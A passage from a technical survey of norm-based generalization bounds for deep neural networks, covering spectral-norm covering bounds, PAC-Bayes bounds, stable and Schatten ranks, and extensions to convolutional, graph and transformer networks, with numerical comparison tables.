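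For a class with fixed limits on the norms, the capacity term comes out as

72 ln(2h) ln(n) × B R / (γ√n).

Extending this to all networks with a grid of norm limits, as for the Frobenius bounds, doubles the constant and adds small terms.

These constants make the bound vacuous for realistic networks. With eight layers, a largest dimension of 4,096, 50,000 examples and all reference matrices zero, the factor 72 ln(2h) ln(n)/√n is about 31 and L^(3/2) is about 23. No margin can exceed √2 × BP, so BP/γ is at least 0.7 for any useful γ. The capacity term is therefore at least about 500, whatever the weights are. Telgarsky, who helped prove the bound, calls it "loose in practice" in his *Deep learning theory lecture notes*. One reason he gives is that the induction allows for the worst case in each layer separately, even when no single input could produce all of those worst cases together.

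### The (2,1) norm compared with the Frobenius norm

The (2,1) norm of a matrix is the sum of the lengths of its rows, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. For a matrix with h rows, the (2,1) norm is therefore at least the Frobenius norm, with equality when only one row is nonzero, and at most √h times the Frobenius norm, with equality when all rows are equally long. So a_i² lies between the stable rank of the layer and h times the stable rank.

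A sharper lower limit holds because no row is longer than the spectral norm. The sum of the row lengths is therefore at least the sum of their squares divided by the spectral norm, which makes a_i at least the stable rank r, and a_i² at least r². A matrix with r orthogonal rows of length 1 and zeros elsewhere reaches this limit. At the other extreme, a matrix with the same stable rank but equally long rows has a_i² = hr. Rotating the outputs of a layer can turn one case into the other without changing the spectral or Frobenius norm, so the (2,1) norm also depends on how evenly the weight is spread over the units.

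*On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2018) gives the covering bound as √(L³hr/n), up to logarithms, for layers with spectral norm 1 and rank r. This form corresponds to the case where the rows of each weight matrix are equally long. The table compares it with the Frobenius-product bound for ten layers of width 1,000 and spectral norm 1. Each entry is the number of examples, in units of (B/γ)², at which the capacity term falls to about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

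| Stable rank r | Frobenius product, L·r^L | Covering bound, r nonzero rows, L³r² | Covering bound, equal rows, L³hr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 4 × 10^3 | 2 × 10^6 |
| 4 | 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^4 | 4 × 10^6 |
| 10 | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 10^21 | 10^7 | 10^8 |

With equal rows and constants ignored, the covering bound becomes the smaller one at a stable rank of about 4. Its constants are much larger, and including them for 50,000 examples moves the crossover to a stable rank of about 20. The covering bound is smaller at high stable rank because it contains at most r², while the other bound contains r^L.

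For convolutional layers, the (2,1) norm of the full weight matrix is a poor choice, because the layer slides a small filter over an image and its matrix contains a copy of the filter for every position. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (Graf, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes the norm larger than that of the filter weights by a factor of at least the number of positions divided by the square root of the filter's area. For a 32 × 32 image and 3 × 3 filters, the factor is at least 341. The paper repeats the sparse approximation directly on the filter weights, which removes this factor. It also extends the bound to residual blocks by covering the two parts of the sum separately and adding the errors.

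Under stronger conditions, the Frobenius norm can replace the (2,1) norm. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length* (Daniely and Granot, 2019) studies networks whose layers have spectral norms below a constant and Frobenius norms at most F, with a sigmoid or a smoothed ReLU as the activation. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, about dF²/t² examples are enough for accuracy t, up to logarithmic factors. F can also bound the distance from reference matrices such as the initial weights. The PAC-Bayes bound also uses the Frobenius norm, but with an explicit factor of h.

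### The lower bound

Bartlett and colleagues prove that the factor P is unavoidable by embedding linear functions in ReLU networks. For any vector w, let the first layer compute w·x and −w·x, let the middle layers copy both values, and let the last layer subtract the second from the first. After the ReLU, the output is

max(w·x, 0) − max(−w·x, 0) = w·x.

The first and last layers have spectral norms √2‖w‖ and √2, and the middle layers have spectral norm 1, so the product is 2‖w‖. A class with product at most P therefore contains every linear function with a weight vector of length at most P/2, and for inputs of length B these functions alone have a complexity of order BP/√n.

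The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide. If only the spectral norms are limited, a_i can be as large as h, and the upper bound is then of order L^(3/2) × h × BP/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Golowich and colleagues later improved the lower bound by a factor of √h, which still leaves a gap of a factor of L^(3/2) × √h.

The product also grows exponentially with depth unless the spectral norms are close to 1 or smaller. Ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, give P = 1,024. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that the norm-based bounds it reviews, including covering and PAC-Bayes bounds, scale at least with this product.

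### The AlexNet experiments

Since the bound is too large to use as a guarantee, Bartlett and colleagues tested whether it ranks learning problems correctly. On every dataset, they trained an AlexNet without normalization or regularization, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. They also trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels.

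On CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms closely tracked the generalization gap, which the paper calls excess risk. Both were larger for random labels than for true ones. The Euclidean norm of all the weights together did not track the gap in this way.

The next comparison used the margins of all the training examples. Before normalization, the distributions of margins for true and random labels looked similar, although the network trained on random labels had only memorized them. Bartlett and colleagues then divided each margin by R‖X‖_F/n, where X is the matrix of training inputs. This divisor is the capacity term without γ and the logarithms, so larger normalized margins mean a smaller bound. The normalized margins were clearly larger for true labels than for random labels.

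The normalized margins also ordered the datasets sensibly. They were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, which is a harder task. When both datasets had random labels, the margins were slightly smaller for MNIST. CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on CIFAR-100 was large.

Normalized margins depend only on the direction of the weights, so the growth of the weights during training cancels out, and the distribution of these margins settled down. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, later proved that this direction converges for a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks, once they classify every training example correctly. Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and their experiments on AlexNet agreed with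 it.

In Bartlett and colleagues' experiments, weight decay hardly changed the normalized margins at any strength tried. This fits earlier findings that explicit regularization contributes little to test accuracy. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the noisy images made from the 100 training images with the smallest margins, but for only 0.04% of those made from images with large margins.

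The experiments provide little evidence about which second norm belongs in the bound. The published plots use the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, which appeared in an earlier version of the theorem. Bartlett and colleagues report that switching to the (2,1) norm or the Frobenius norm made a negligible difference.

All of these results come from one architecture and one basic training recipe. Spectral norms correlate with the generalization gap across training epochs and between true and random labels, and the ordering of the datasets is a correlation across tasks. The depth and width never changed, so the experiments did not test the factor of L^(3/2) or the dependence on h, and they cannot show whether R would rank networks of different shapes correctly. Graf and colleagues similarly found that in a ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers, the layers' Lipschitz constants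 and distances from initialization tended to increase with the difficulty of the dataset, but this is also a comparison within a single architecture.

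## The PAC-Bayes bound and the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm

The covering bound keeps the width inside a logarithm by using the (2,1) norm, which can be √h times the Frobenius norm. In their PAC-Bayes paper, Neyshabur and colleagues use the Frobenius norm itself and need a much shorter proof, but the width appears as an explicit factor. Fix a margin γ before training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every ReLU network with L layers of width at most h satisfies

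test error ≤ training margin loss at γ + O( √( (B²L²h ln(Lh) Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ²n) ) ),

where Φ = P² × (r_1 + … + r_L), P is again the product of the spectral norms, and r_i is the stable rank of layer i.

Choosing γ after training, which the covering bound allows directly, requires applying this theorem to a list of margins and splitting δ among them.

### From a noisy network back to the trained one

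The PAC-Bayes guarantee carries over to the noiseless network if, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 for every input of length at most B. The proof uses only the draws of noise with this property.

Under any remaining draw, the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2. If the trained network misclassifies an example, the noisy network therefore has a margin below γ/2 on it. If the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the trained network has a margin below γ there. This gives two inequalities:

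- test error of the trained network ≤ margin loss of the noisy network at γ/2 on new data
- margin loss of the noisy network at γ/2 on the training data ≤ margin loss of the trained network at γ on the training data

The PAC-Bayes theorem links the two noisy losses. Discarding at most half of the draws raises the divergence from KL to at most 2(KL + 1), and the result is

test error ≤ training margin loss at γ + 4√( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

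This inequality holds for any model that outputs scores. More noise makes the KL divergence smaller, so the goal in the rest of the proof is to find the largest noise that a ReLU network tolerates.

### How noise in the weights moves the output

Let U_i be the noise added to W_i, and suppose that ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L in every layer. The perturbation lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues limits the movement of the output to

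e × B × P × (‖U_1‖/‖W_1‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖),

where e is about 2.718.

The proof follows one input through both networks. Let g be the output of layer i in the trained network before the ReLU, let g′ be the corresponding output in the noisy network, and let Δ_i be the distance between them. Write W and U for the weights and noise of the next layer. The outputs of that layer differ by

(W + U)φ(g′) − Wφ(g) = (W + U)(φ(g′) − φ(g)) + Uφ(g).

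The term (W + U)(φ(g′) − φ(g)) is the old error. The ReLU does not increase it, and the noisy matrix stretches it by at most ‖W‖ + ‖U‖, which is at most (1 + 1/L)‖W‖. The term Uφ(g) is new error, and its length is at most ‖U‖ times the length of φ(g), which is at most B‖W_1‖…‖W_i‖. Therefore

Δ_(i+1) ≤ (1 + 1/L) ‖W_(i+1)‖ Δ_i + ‖U_(i+1)‖ × B‖W_1‖…‖W_i‖.

The recursion becomes simpler if we measure the error relative to the longest output that the layers so far could produce. Let D_i = Δ_i / (B‖W_1‖…‖W_i‖). Dividing the inequality by B‖W_1‖…‖W_(i+1)‖ gives

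D_(i+1) ≤ (1 + 1/L) D_i + ‖U_(i+1)‖/‖W_(i+1)‖.

Both networks receive the same input, so D_0 = 0. Suppose D_i is at most (1 + 1/L)^i times the sum of the first i noise ratios. The next layer multiplies this bound by 1 + 1/L and adds one more ratio, so the claim also holds for i + 1 layers. After L layers the factor is (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e, and multiplying D_L by BP gives the lemma.

The condition on the size of the noise keeps the factor from growing exponentially with depth. Without it, a noise ratio of 0.1 in each layer of a 50-layer network would allow a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, instead of e.

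In the two-layer example with W_1 = diag(2, 1, 1) and P = 2, adding 0.1 to the top-left entry of W_1 gives a noise ratio of 0.05, so the lemma bounds the change in the output by 0.27B. The actual change is 0.1·max(x_1, 0), which is at most 0.1B.

### The noise a network tolerates

The proof first rescales the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β, with β^L = P. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each weight. By a standard tail bound, the spectral norm of an h × h noise matrix exceeds t with probability at most 2h·exp(−t²/(2hσ²)). Therefore, with probability at least 1/2, all L noise matrices have spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)).

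The lemma then limits the movement of the output to eBβ^(L−1) × L × σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Setting this below γ/4, with a spare factor of e for a later step, gives

σ = γ / (42 L B β^(L−1) √(h ln(4Lh))).

This formula contains all the explicit factors of the theorem. The noise in L layers can add up at the output, so each layer gets only 1/L of the tolerance. The factor √h appears because an h × h matrix of independent random entries of size σ stretches some direction by about √h × σ. Since KL is proportional to 1/σ², it contains these factors as L² and h.

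The factor ln(Lh) is an artefact of the tail bound, and sharper results for Gaussian matrices would remove it. For ten layers of width 1,000, the tail bound allows a spectral norm of 146σ, whereas a Gaussian matrix of this size has a spectral norm close to 2√h × σ, or 63σ. The factor L² may also be pessimistic. For any one input, the sum of independent errors from L layers would typically grow like √L, but the lemma allows for the case where the errors all point the same way.

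### The distance from the prior

The Frobenius norms enter through KL. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance σ², so

KL = (‖W_1‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²) / (2σ²).

Substituting σ turns this into

KL = 882 × (B²L²h ln(4Lh)/γ²) × β^(2L−2) × (‖W_1‖_F² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²).

Because every layer has spectral norm β, the product β^(2L−2)‖W_i‖_F² equals β^(2L) × ‖W_i‖_F²/β², which is P² × r_i. Summing over the layers gives Φ.

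The stable rank appears because the other L − 1 layers magnify the noise in W_i, but W_i itself does not. The tolerance of layer i thus depends on P/‖W_i‖, and its distance from the prior depends on ‖W_i‖_F. Multiplying the two gives P × ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖, whose square is P² times the stable rank r_i.

The prior can be centred at any point chosen before the training data is seen. Centring it at the initial weights would replace ‖W_i‖_F with the distance the layer moved during training. The rescaling step would then rescale the initial weights too, so a proof would need a separate noise scale for each layer.

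The constants make the bound vacuous. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000, each with spectral norm 1 and stable rank 4, a margin as large as the inputs (γ = B), and 50,000 training examples, the capacity term is about 3,500. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy had already computed much tighter, non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds numerically. Much of the looseness therefore comes from replacing the network's actual tolerance to noise with a product of spectral norms.

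### A grid of noise scales

The variance σ² belongs to the prior, which must not depend on the training data, but the formula for σ contains β, which depends on the trained weights. The solution is to choose a list of values b in advance, apply the PAC-Bayes bound once for each, and use the result for a value close to β. If b differs from β by at most β/L, then b^(L−1) differs from β^(L−1) by at most a factor of e, and the formula for σ includes a spare factor to allow for this.

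A short list is enough, because the theorem holds trivially outside a narrow range of β:

- If P < γ/(2B), every score is smaller than γ/2 in absolute value. No margin can then exceed γ, so the margin loss is 1.
- If P > γ√n/(2B), the capacity term exceeds 1.

The largest relevant β is therefore only n^(1/(2L)) times the smallest, and about L × n^(1/(2L)) values cover the range. With ten layers and 50,000 examples, this is about 17 values. Giving each value a failure probability of δ/17 adds ln 17, or about 2.8, to the numerator, where the KL term is about 4 × 10^10 in the example above. The lower end of the range also guarantees that ‖U_i‖ ≤ ‖W_i‖/L, which the perturbation lemma requires.

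### The stable rank as a soft count of parameters

An h × h matrix of rank r has r(2h − r) free parameters, which is close to 2hr when r is much smaller than h. The quantity h × (r_1 + … + r_L) in the PAC-Bayes bound is therefore within a factor of about 2 of the number of parameters in a network whose layers have ordinary ranks r_1, …, r_L. A direction with a small singular value adds 1 to the ordinary rank but only a fraction to the stable rank.

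*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that the weight matrices of well-trained networks nearly always keep their full rank while their stable rank shrinks. A count based on the ordinary rank would not reflect this change.

The stable rank also limits how well a layer can suppress noise in its input. If independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation ‖x‖ is added to each coordinate of an input x, the expected squared change in Wx is ‖W‖_F²‖x‖². The squared length of Wx is at most ‖W‖²‖x‖², so the ratio of the first quantity to the second is at least the stable rank. In a layer with a stable rank of 100, the expected squared length of the output noise is at least 100 times that of the signal, even for the input that the layer transmits best. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks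 and GANs*, use this result to argue for controlling the stable rank during training.

P and the stable ranks can change separately. Spectral normalization divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which reduces P but doesn't change the stable rank. Sanyal and colleagues instead shrink the smaller singular values. For example, they turn the 3 × 3 identity matrix into diag(1, 1/√2, 1/√2), which lowers the stable rank from 3 to 2 but keeps the rank at 3 and the spectral norm at 1. With the same limit on the Lipschitz constant, reducing the stable ranks of a 110-layer residual network (ResNet110) to 30% of their original values made it much less sensitive to noise than spectral normalization did.

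### How the bounds compare as networks get deeper

If every layer has spectral norm 1, stable rank 4 and width 1,000, then Φ = 4L and the numerator L²hΦ is 4,000 × L³. The table compares this with the numerator of the peeling bound, L × 4^L, and with the range of the covering bound, omitting constants, logarithms and the common factor B²/γ².

| Layers L | Peeling bound, L × 4^L | PAC-Bayes bound, L²hΦ | Covering bound, 16L³ to 4,000L³ |
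|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 × 10^3 | 5 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^3 to 5 × 10^5 |
| 10 | 1 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^4 to 4 × 10^6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^5 to 3.2 × 10^7 |
| 50 | 6 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^6 to 5 × 10^8 |

Doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers multiplies the PAC-Bayes numerator by 8 and the peeling numerator by about 2 million. For a general stable rank r, the PAC-Bayes bound is smaller than the peeling bound when r^(L−1) exceeds L²h. At a width of 1,000, this first happens at 20 layers for r = 2, at 10 layers for r = 4 and at 6 layers for r = 10.

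Including the constants moves the crossover for stable rank 4 from 10 layers to 18, because the peeling bound has small constants, while the PAC-Bayes bound has a factor of about 119√ln(4Lh) after taking the square root. At 18 layers, both capacity terms are in the thousands for 50,000 examples with γ = B.

### Why the revised covering bound is better

The first version of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries instead of the (2,1) norm. The PAC-Bayes bound was clearly better than this version for dense matrices. If all h² entries have the same size, their absolute values sum to h‖W‖_F, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound contains only √h‖W‖_F. The covering bound was better for very sparse matrices, in which most units have no sizeable weights.

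Bartlett and colleagues then replaced the sum of absolute values with the (2,1) norm, and Neyshabur and colleagues call the new bound "strictly better" than their own. The comparison takes two inequalities. Let a_i be the ratio of the (2,1) norm to the spectral norm, as in the covering complexity R. For any L positive numbers,

(a_1^(2/3) + … + a_L^(2/3))³ ≤ L² × (a_1² + … + a_L²),

and a_i² is at most h × r_i. Together they give R² ≤ L²hΦ. The two sides are equal when every layer has the same ratio and all rows are equally long, which is why the upper end of the covering range in the table matches the PAC-Bayes column exactly.

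This ranking ignores constants and logarithms, which favour the PAC-Bayes bound. For ten layers of width 1,000 with stable rank 4, 50,000 examples and γ = B, the published covering constants give a capacity term between about 3,300 and 53,000, depending on how evenly the weight is spread over the rows. The corresponding PAC-Bayes term is about 3,500. Neither number is a useful guarantee, but which bound is smaller in practice depends on more than the norms.

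### When the bound beats counting parameters

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with L layers of width h, it is of order L²h², up to logarithmic factors, and it bounds the generalization gap by about √(L²h²/n) without using norms or margins. A norm bound improves on this only if the weights have special structure.

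The case most favourable to the PAC-Bayes bound is BP/γ close to 1, near the lower limit of 0.7 for any useful γ. If all layers have stable rank r, the numerator is then L³hr, which is below L²h² only when r < h/L. For ten layers of width 1,000, the stable rank has to be below 100. Orthogonal matrices have a stable rank of 1,000 and matrices of independent Gaussian entries about h/4, or 250, so both are too high. Neyshabur and colleagues accept this, arguing that norm bounds can help only when the weights have structure such as similar units, reduced rank or rows close to zero.

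The condition on BP/γ is hard to meet. Suppose γ = B and each of the ten layers has spectral norm 1.5. Then P² is about 3,300, and the stable rank would have to be below 0.03, which is impossible because stable rank is always at least 1. Even with a stable rank of 4, the spectral norms have to stay below about 1.17.

Trained networks can be far from this favourable case. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, varying the width of the adjustable layers from 64 to 4,096. The generalization gap was about 2 percentage points at every width. The covering measure, normalized by the margin, was between 2 × 10^15 and 1.5 × 10^16, while the estimated VC dimension was between 9 × 10^8 and 2 × 10^10. The covering measure was therefore roughly a million times larger than the VC dimension it was meant to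 improve on. Since R² ≤ L²hΦ, the PAC-Bayes numerator cannot be smaller than that of the covering bound on the same networks.

Part of this loss comes from giving the prior and the noise the same variance. If the prior has its own variance s², chosen from a separate grid, and N is the total number of weights, the best choice gives

KL = (N/2) × ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(Nσ²)),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of all squared weights. Because ln(1 + x) is at most x, this is never larger than the earlier value ‖w‖²/(2σ²). When the norms are large, KL grows only with their logarithm, and the bound behaves like a parameter count. In the ten-layer example, this change alone reduces the capacity term from 3,500 to about 120.

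Li and Xu attribute the size of spectral-norm bounds to the same step. Replacing ln(1 + x) with x in their own sharper theorem gives a bound close to that of Neyshabur and colleagues, and in their example with a single weight, the replacement makes the bound exponentially larger. Their sharper measure also uses the spectrum of the features that the network computes on the data. On the MNIST networks it was between 5 × 10^7 and 6 × 10^7, far below the VC dimension but still far above the number of training images.

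### Noise that differs by direction

The proof of Neyshabur and colleagues adds noise of the same variance to every weight, although a network may be very sensitive to some weights and barely sensitive to others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the variance differ by direction. The prior is still a Gaussian centred at zero with variance σ² in every direction, but the noise u has covariance σ²R, where R is a matrix that can be chosen in the proof.

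Their framework also replaces the perturbation lemma with a sensitivity matrix A, which can be any matrix for which the noise u changes every score by at most ‖Au‖. The expected squared length of Au is σ² times the trace of ARAᵀ, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. A concentration inequality then gives the largest σ for which ‖Au‖ stays below γ/4 with probability at least 1/2. This avoids bounding the spectral norm of each noise matrix, which was the source of the factor ln(Lh). Given A, the choice

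R = (I + cAᵀA)^(−1), with c proportional to ‖w‖²/γ²,

makes an upper bound on KL as small as possible, by putting less noise in the directions to which the output is more sensitive.

Different choices of A lead to different bounds:

- **A diagonal A** treats all weights in a layer alike. The resulting numerator is L²h²Φ, so h² replaces h ln(Lh).
- **A low-rank A** uses the fact that a network with K classes has only K outputs. At any given input, small changes to a layer's weights affect the outputs through at most K directions. The numerator becomes L²KΦ.

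The diagonal version is worse for any realistic network. For ten layers of width 1,000, h² is about 100 times larger than h ln(Lh). h² is smaller only if h is smaller than ln(Lh), which at a width of 10 requires more than 2,000 layers. Yi and colleagues nevertheless describe their bound as tighter for deep networks because it has no logarithm of the depth. The extra factor of h arises because ‖Au‖ contains the Frobenius norm of the noise, which is about hσ, instead of its spectral norm, which is about 2√h × σ.

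With ten classes, the low-rank version would reduce the numerator for ten layers in the table from 4 million to 40,000. However, the proof replaces the change in the output with its first-order Taylor approximation, so it does not cover noise of a fixed nonzero size.

The K directions also pose a problem because they depend on the input, while the margin lemma requires the noise to change the output only slightly for all inputs at once. In a linear network Wx with 1,000 inputs and 10 outputs, noise with variance σ² in each weight moves the output by about √10 × σB, or 3.2σB, for one fixed x of length B. For the worst x of that length, it moves the output by about 35σB. The low-rank choice of σ accounts only for the movement at a single input, so it violates the lemma's condition here. The factor K is therefore not yet established for the theorem as stated.

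The reduction from h to K comes entirely from the sensitivity matrix, and the direction-dependent noise does not improve these rates. In both proofs, Yi and colleagues bound the trace of ARAᵀ by the trace of AAᵀ, which is its value for equal noise, and the optimized R adds a positive term to the KL divergence. Equal noise with the same A would therefore give the same numerators with slightly better constants.

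The framework also covers other architectures. For residual networks, ‖W_i‖ + 1 replaces ‖W_i‖ in the product, because each layer adds its input to its output. For convolutional networks, the length of the filter replaces the Frobenius norm of the full weight matrix, so the bound counts repeated weights only once. The proof for circular convolutions works with frequencies and assumes that the ReLU does not mix them, which is only approximately true.

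*Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the method to networks that take graphs as inputs. According to the paper, the framework's separate sensitivity matrices for each layer may miss interactions between layers and leave the bounds loose. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method to graph networks under attack.

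## Bounds that depend on the rank of the layers

Small singular values barely affect the stable rank, but the PAC-Bayes bound multiplies it by P², the squared product of the spectral norms, which is often very large. Parameter-counting bounds depend only logarithmically on the norms but count every weight in full. Work from 2025 and 2026 interpolates between the two kinds of bound by measuring how quickly the singular values of each layer fall.

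### The Schatten quantity

For a matrix with singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … and a number p between 0 and 2, the Schatten p quantity is

σ_1^p + σ_2^p + …

The sum of the pth powers of the singular values of a weight matrix W is the squared Frobenius norm when p = 2. As p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly 1, so the sum approaches the rank. Dividing the sum by ‖W‖^p, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, gives a soft rank that does not change when W is rescaled. The soft rank approaches the ordinary rank as p approaches 0 and equals the stable rank at p = 2.

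A 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1 has rank 100 and stable rank 1.99. The sum of the pth powers of its singular values is 1 + 99 × √0.1, or about 32, at p = 1/2, and 10.9 at p = 1. Each of the 99 small singular values adds almost 1 to the sum when p is close to 0, and almost nothing when p is large.

### Splitting a matrix at a threshold

Ledent and colleagues build on the covering-number proof, in which a finite list of matrices must approximate every layer. Their main step is to split each weight matrix into two parts and cover each part by a different method. Suppose W is h × h with Schatten p quantity at most S, the inputs have length at most B, and the list must approximate every output coordinate to within t. Let τ be a threshold.

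The part of W with singular values above τ has rank at most S/τ^p, because each of these singular values contributes more than τ^p to the sum. A matrix of rank k has fewer than 2hk free parameters, so the logarithm of the list size for this part is about 2hS/τ^p, up to a logarithmic factor.

The remaining part has at most h singular values, each at most τ, so its squared Frobenius norm is at most hτ². A norm-based cover of this part has a log list size of about hτ²B²/t².

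Raising τ shrinks the first cost and increases the second. They balance when τ^(p+2) is about St²/B², and the total is then of order

h × S^(2/(p+2)) × (B/t)^(2p/(p+2)).

At p = 0 this is h times the rank, and it depends on the accuracy t only logarithmically. At p = 2 it is h‖W‖_F B/t.

The rest of the proof tracks the errors through the later layers, as Bartlett and colleagues do, which brings in P. The list controls the error in each output coordinate separately, but the proof needs a bound on the Euclidean norm of the whole error vector entering the next layer. Each coordinate therefore has to be more accurate by a factor of √h, which multiplies the log of the list size by h^(p/(p+2)).

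### The bound for fully connected networks

Suppose every layer has width h and soft rank q. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem of Ledent and colleagues then says that the test error exceeds the training margin loss at γ by at most

√(L²hE/n) + √(L³/n),

plus the usual term for an unlucky sample, where

E = q^(2/(p+2)) × (h(LBP/γ)²)^(p/(p+2)).

E serves as a rank. It is a weighted geometric mean of the soft rank and h(LBP/γ)², and a smaller p puts more weight on the soft rank. The bound holds for all p at once, so one can choose p after training. The general theorem allows a different p for each layer.

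At p = 0, E is the ordinary rank r, and the number of examples needed grows as L²hr. One factor of L comes from adding up the layers and the other from the logarithm of the product of spectral norms, which now appears only there. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 4, L²hr is 400,000, a tenth of the PAC-Bayes numerator for layers with spectral norm 1, stable rank 4 and γ = B. If the spectral norms rise to 1.5, the PAC-Bayes numerator grows about 3,300-fold, while the rank bound changes only through logarithms. But if the matrices have full rank, L²hr becomes L²h², which is L times the number of parameters. Trained weight matrices nearly always have full rank, so whether the theorem helps in practice depends mostly on its bounds for positive p.

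At p = 2, the squared capacity is L³h^(3/2)√r × BP/γ, where r is now the stable rank. This is the geometric mean of the parameter count L²h² and a norm measure, L⁴hr(BP/γ)². The theorem therefore never becomes a pure norm bound, and Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that it retains a slight bias towards parameter counting.

The best reference matrix here is usually zero rather than the initial weights, because subtracting a random initial matrix from a low-rank matrix generally leaves a full-rank matrix.

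### When small singular values stop counting

The formula for E shows how small a singular value has to be before a positive p helps. If nearly all h singular values are s times the largest one, then q is about h × s^p, and

E ≈ h × (s × LBP/γ)^(2p/(p+2)).

This is below h only if s is less than γ/(LBP). The condition makes sense because a component of relative size s can change the output by up to s × BP, and the change due to each layer must stay within about 1/L of the margin.

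The table applies the formula to the 100 × 100 example in a network of ten such layers with BP = γ, where the limit on s is 0.1. The second matrix has 99 singular values of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

| p | Soft rank, small values 0.1 | E | Soft rank, small values 0.01 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 102 | 10.9 | 43 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 106 | 1.99 | 34 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 141 | 1.01 | 100 |

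A positive p does not improve the bound for the first matrix, even though its stable rank is below 2. For the second matrix, p = 1 improves the bound by a factor of about 3. If each layer has a spectral norm of 1.5 instead of 1, the limit on s falls from 0.1 to about 0.002, and a positive p no longer improves the bound for the second matrix either.

Because P usually overstates the magnification, Ledent and colleagues prove a second version in which, for each layer, the greatest length of its input over the training set replaces B times the spectral norms of the layers below. This raises the limit on s. They still describe their bounds as vacuous for large networks unless one optimizes them aggressively.

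### Transformers

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) extends the splitting argument to transformers, the architecture behind language models. The input is a list of T tokens, such as words or parts of words, each represented by a vector of h numbers. Each of the L blocks has three h × h weight matrices. The query-key matrix determines how much each token draws on every other token, the value matrix transforms the resulting mixtures, and the feedforward matrix acts on each token separately.

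The model avoids the unlimited magnification of standard attention by shortening every token vector longer than 1 to length 1 after each step. It has one attention head per block and leaves out residual connections and the usual normalization layers.

In the resulting bound, each of the 3L matrices contributes

(Schatten p quantity)^(1/(p+2)) × (C^L × L)^(p/(p+2)) × h^((p+1)/(p+2)).

The capacity term is the sum of these contributions times √(ln(nT)/n). The constant C depends on the limits on the spectral norms, and C^L replaces P as the factor by which the blocks may magnify an error. One can again choose p after training, separately for each matrix.

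Sakai and Imaizumi also prove a version with a single p and norm limits fixed in advance, to compare their bound with earlier ones. The earlier bounds, by Edelman and colleagues (2022) and by Trauger and Tewari (2024), limit sums of column lengths and sums of absolute entries. The table gives the capacity terms when every spectral norm is below a constant, leaving out the factor 1/√n, constants and logarithms.

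| Limit on each matrix | Schatten bound | Edelman and colleagues | Trauger and Tewari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F | √F × C^(L/2) × L × h^(3/4) | F × C^L × L^(3/2) × √h | F × C^L × L^(3/2) × h |
| Rank at most r | √(rLh) | C^L × L^(3/2) × √(rh) | C^L × L^(3/2) × √r × h |
| Spectral norm only | √L × h | C^L × L^(3/2) × h | C^L × L^(3/2) × h^(3/2) |

With a limit on the rank, or on the spectral norm alone, the factor C^L × L^(3/2) shrinks to √L. For 12 blocks and C = 2, it falls from about 170,000 to 3.5. With a limit on the Frobenius norm, C^L shrinks only to its square root, C^(L/2), and the width factor is larger than in the bound of Edelman and colleagues by a factor of h^(1/4). If C is at most 1, C^L is already at most 1, and the larger width factor can outweigh the gain.

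Two details weaken the comparison. The factor is √L only if the limits are fixed before training, and the version with p chosen afterwards has L instead. The table's entries for the earlier bounds also come from worst-case conversions between norms, which are tight when all the elements of a matrix are equal. For a particular trained matrix, an earlier bound may be much smaller than the table suggests.

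Sakai and Imaizumi then computed the leading factors of the bounds from the published weights of BERT Miniatures, a set of small language models of different depths and widths. As depth or width increased, their factor grew more slowly than the factor from Edelman and colleagues. They report only growth relative to the smallest model, and they expect the bounds to be vacuous. The models were published without the training losses needed to measure a generalization gap.

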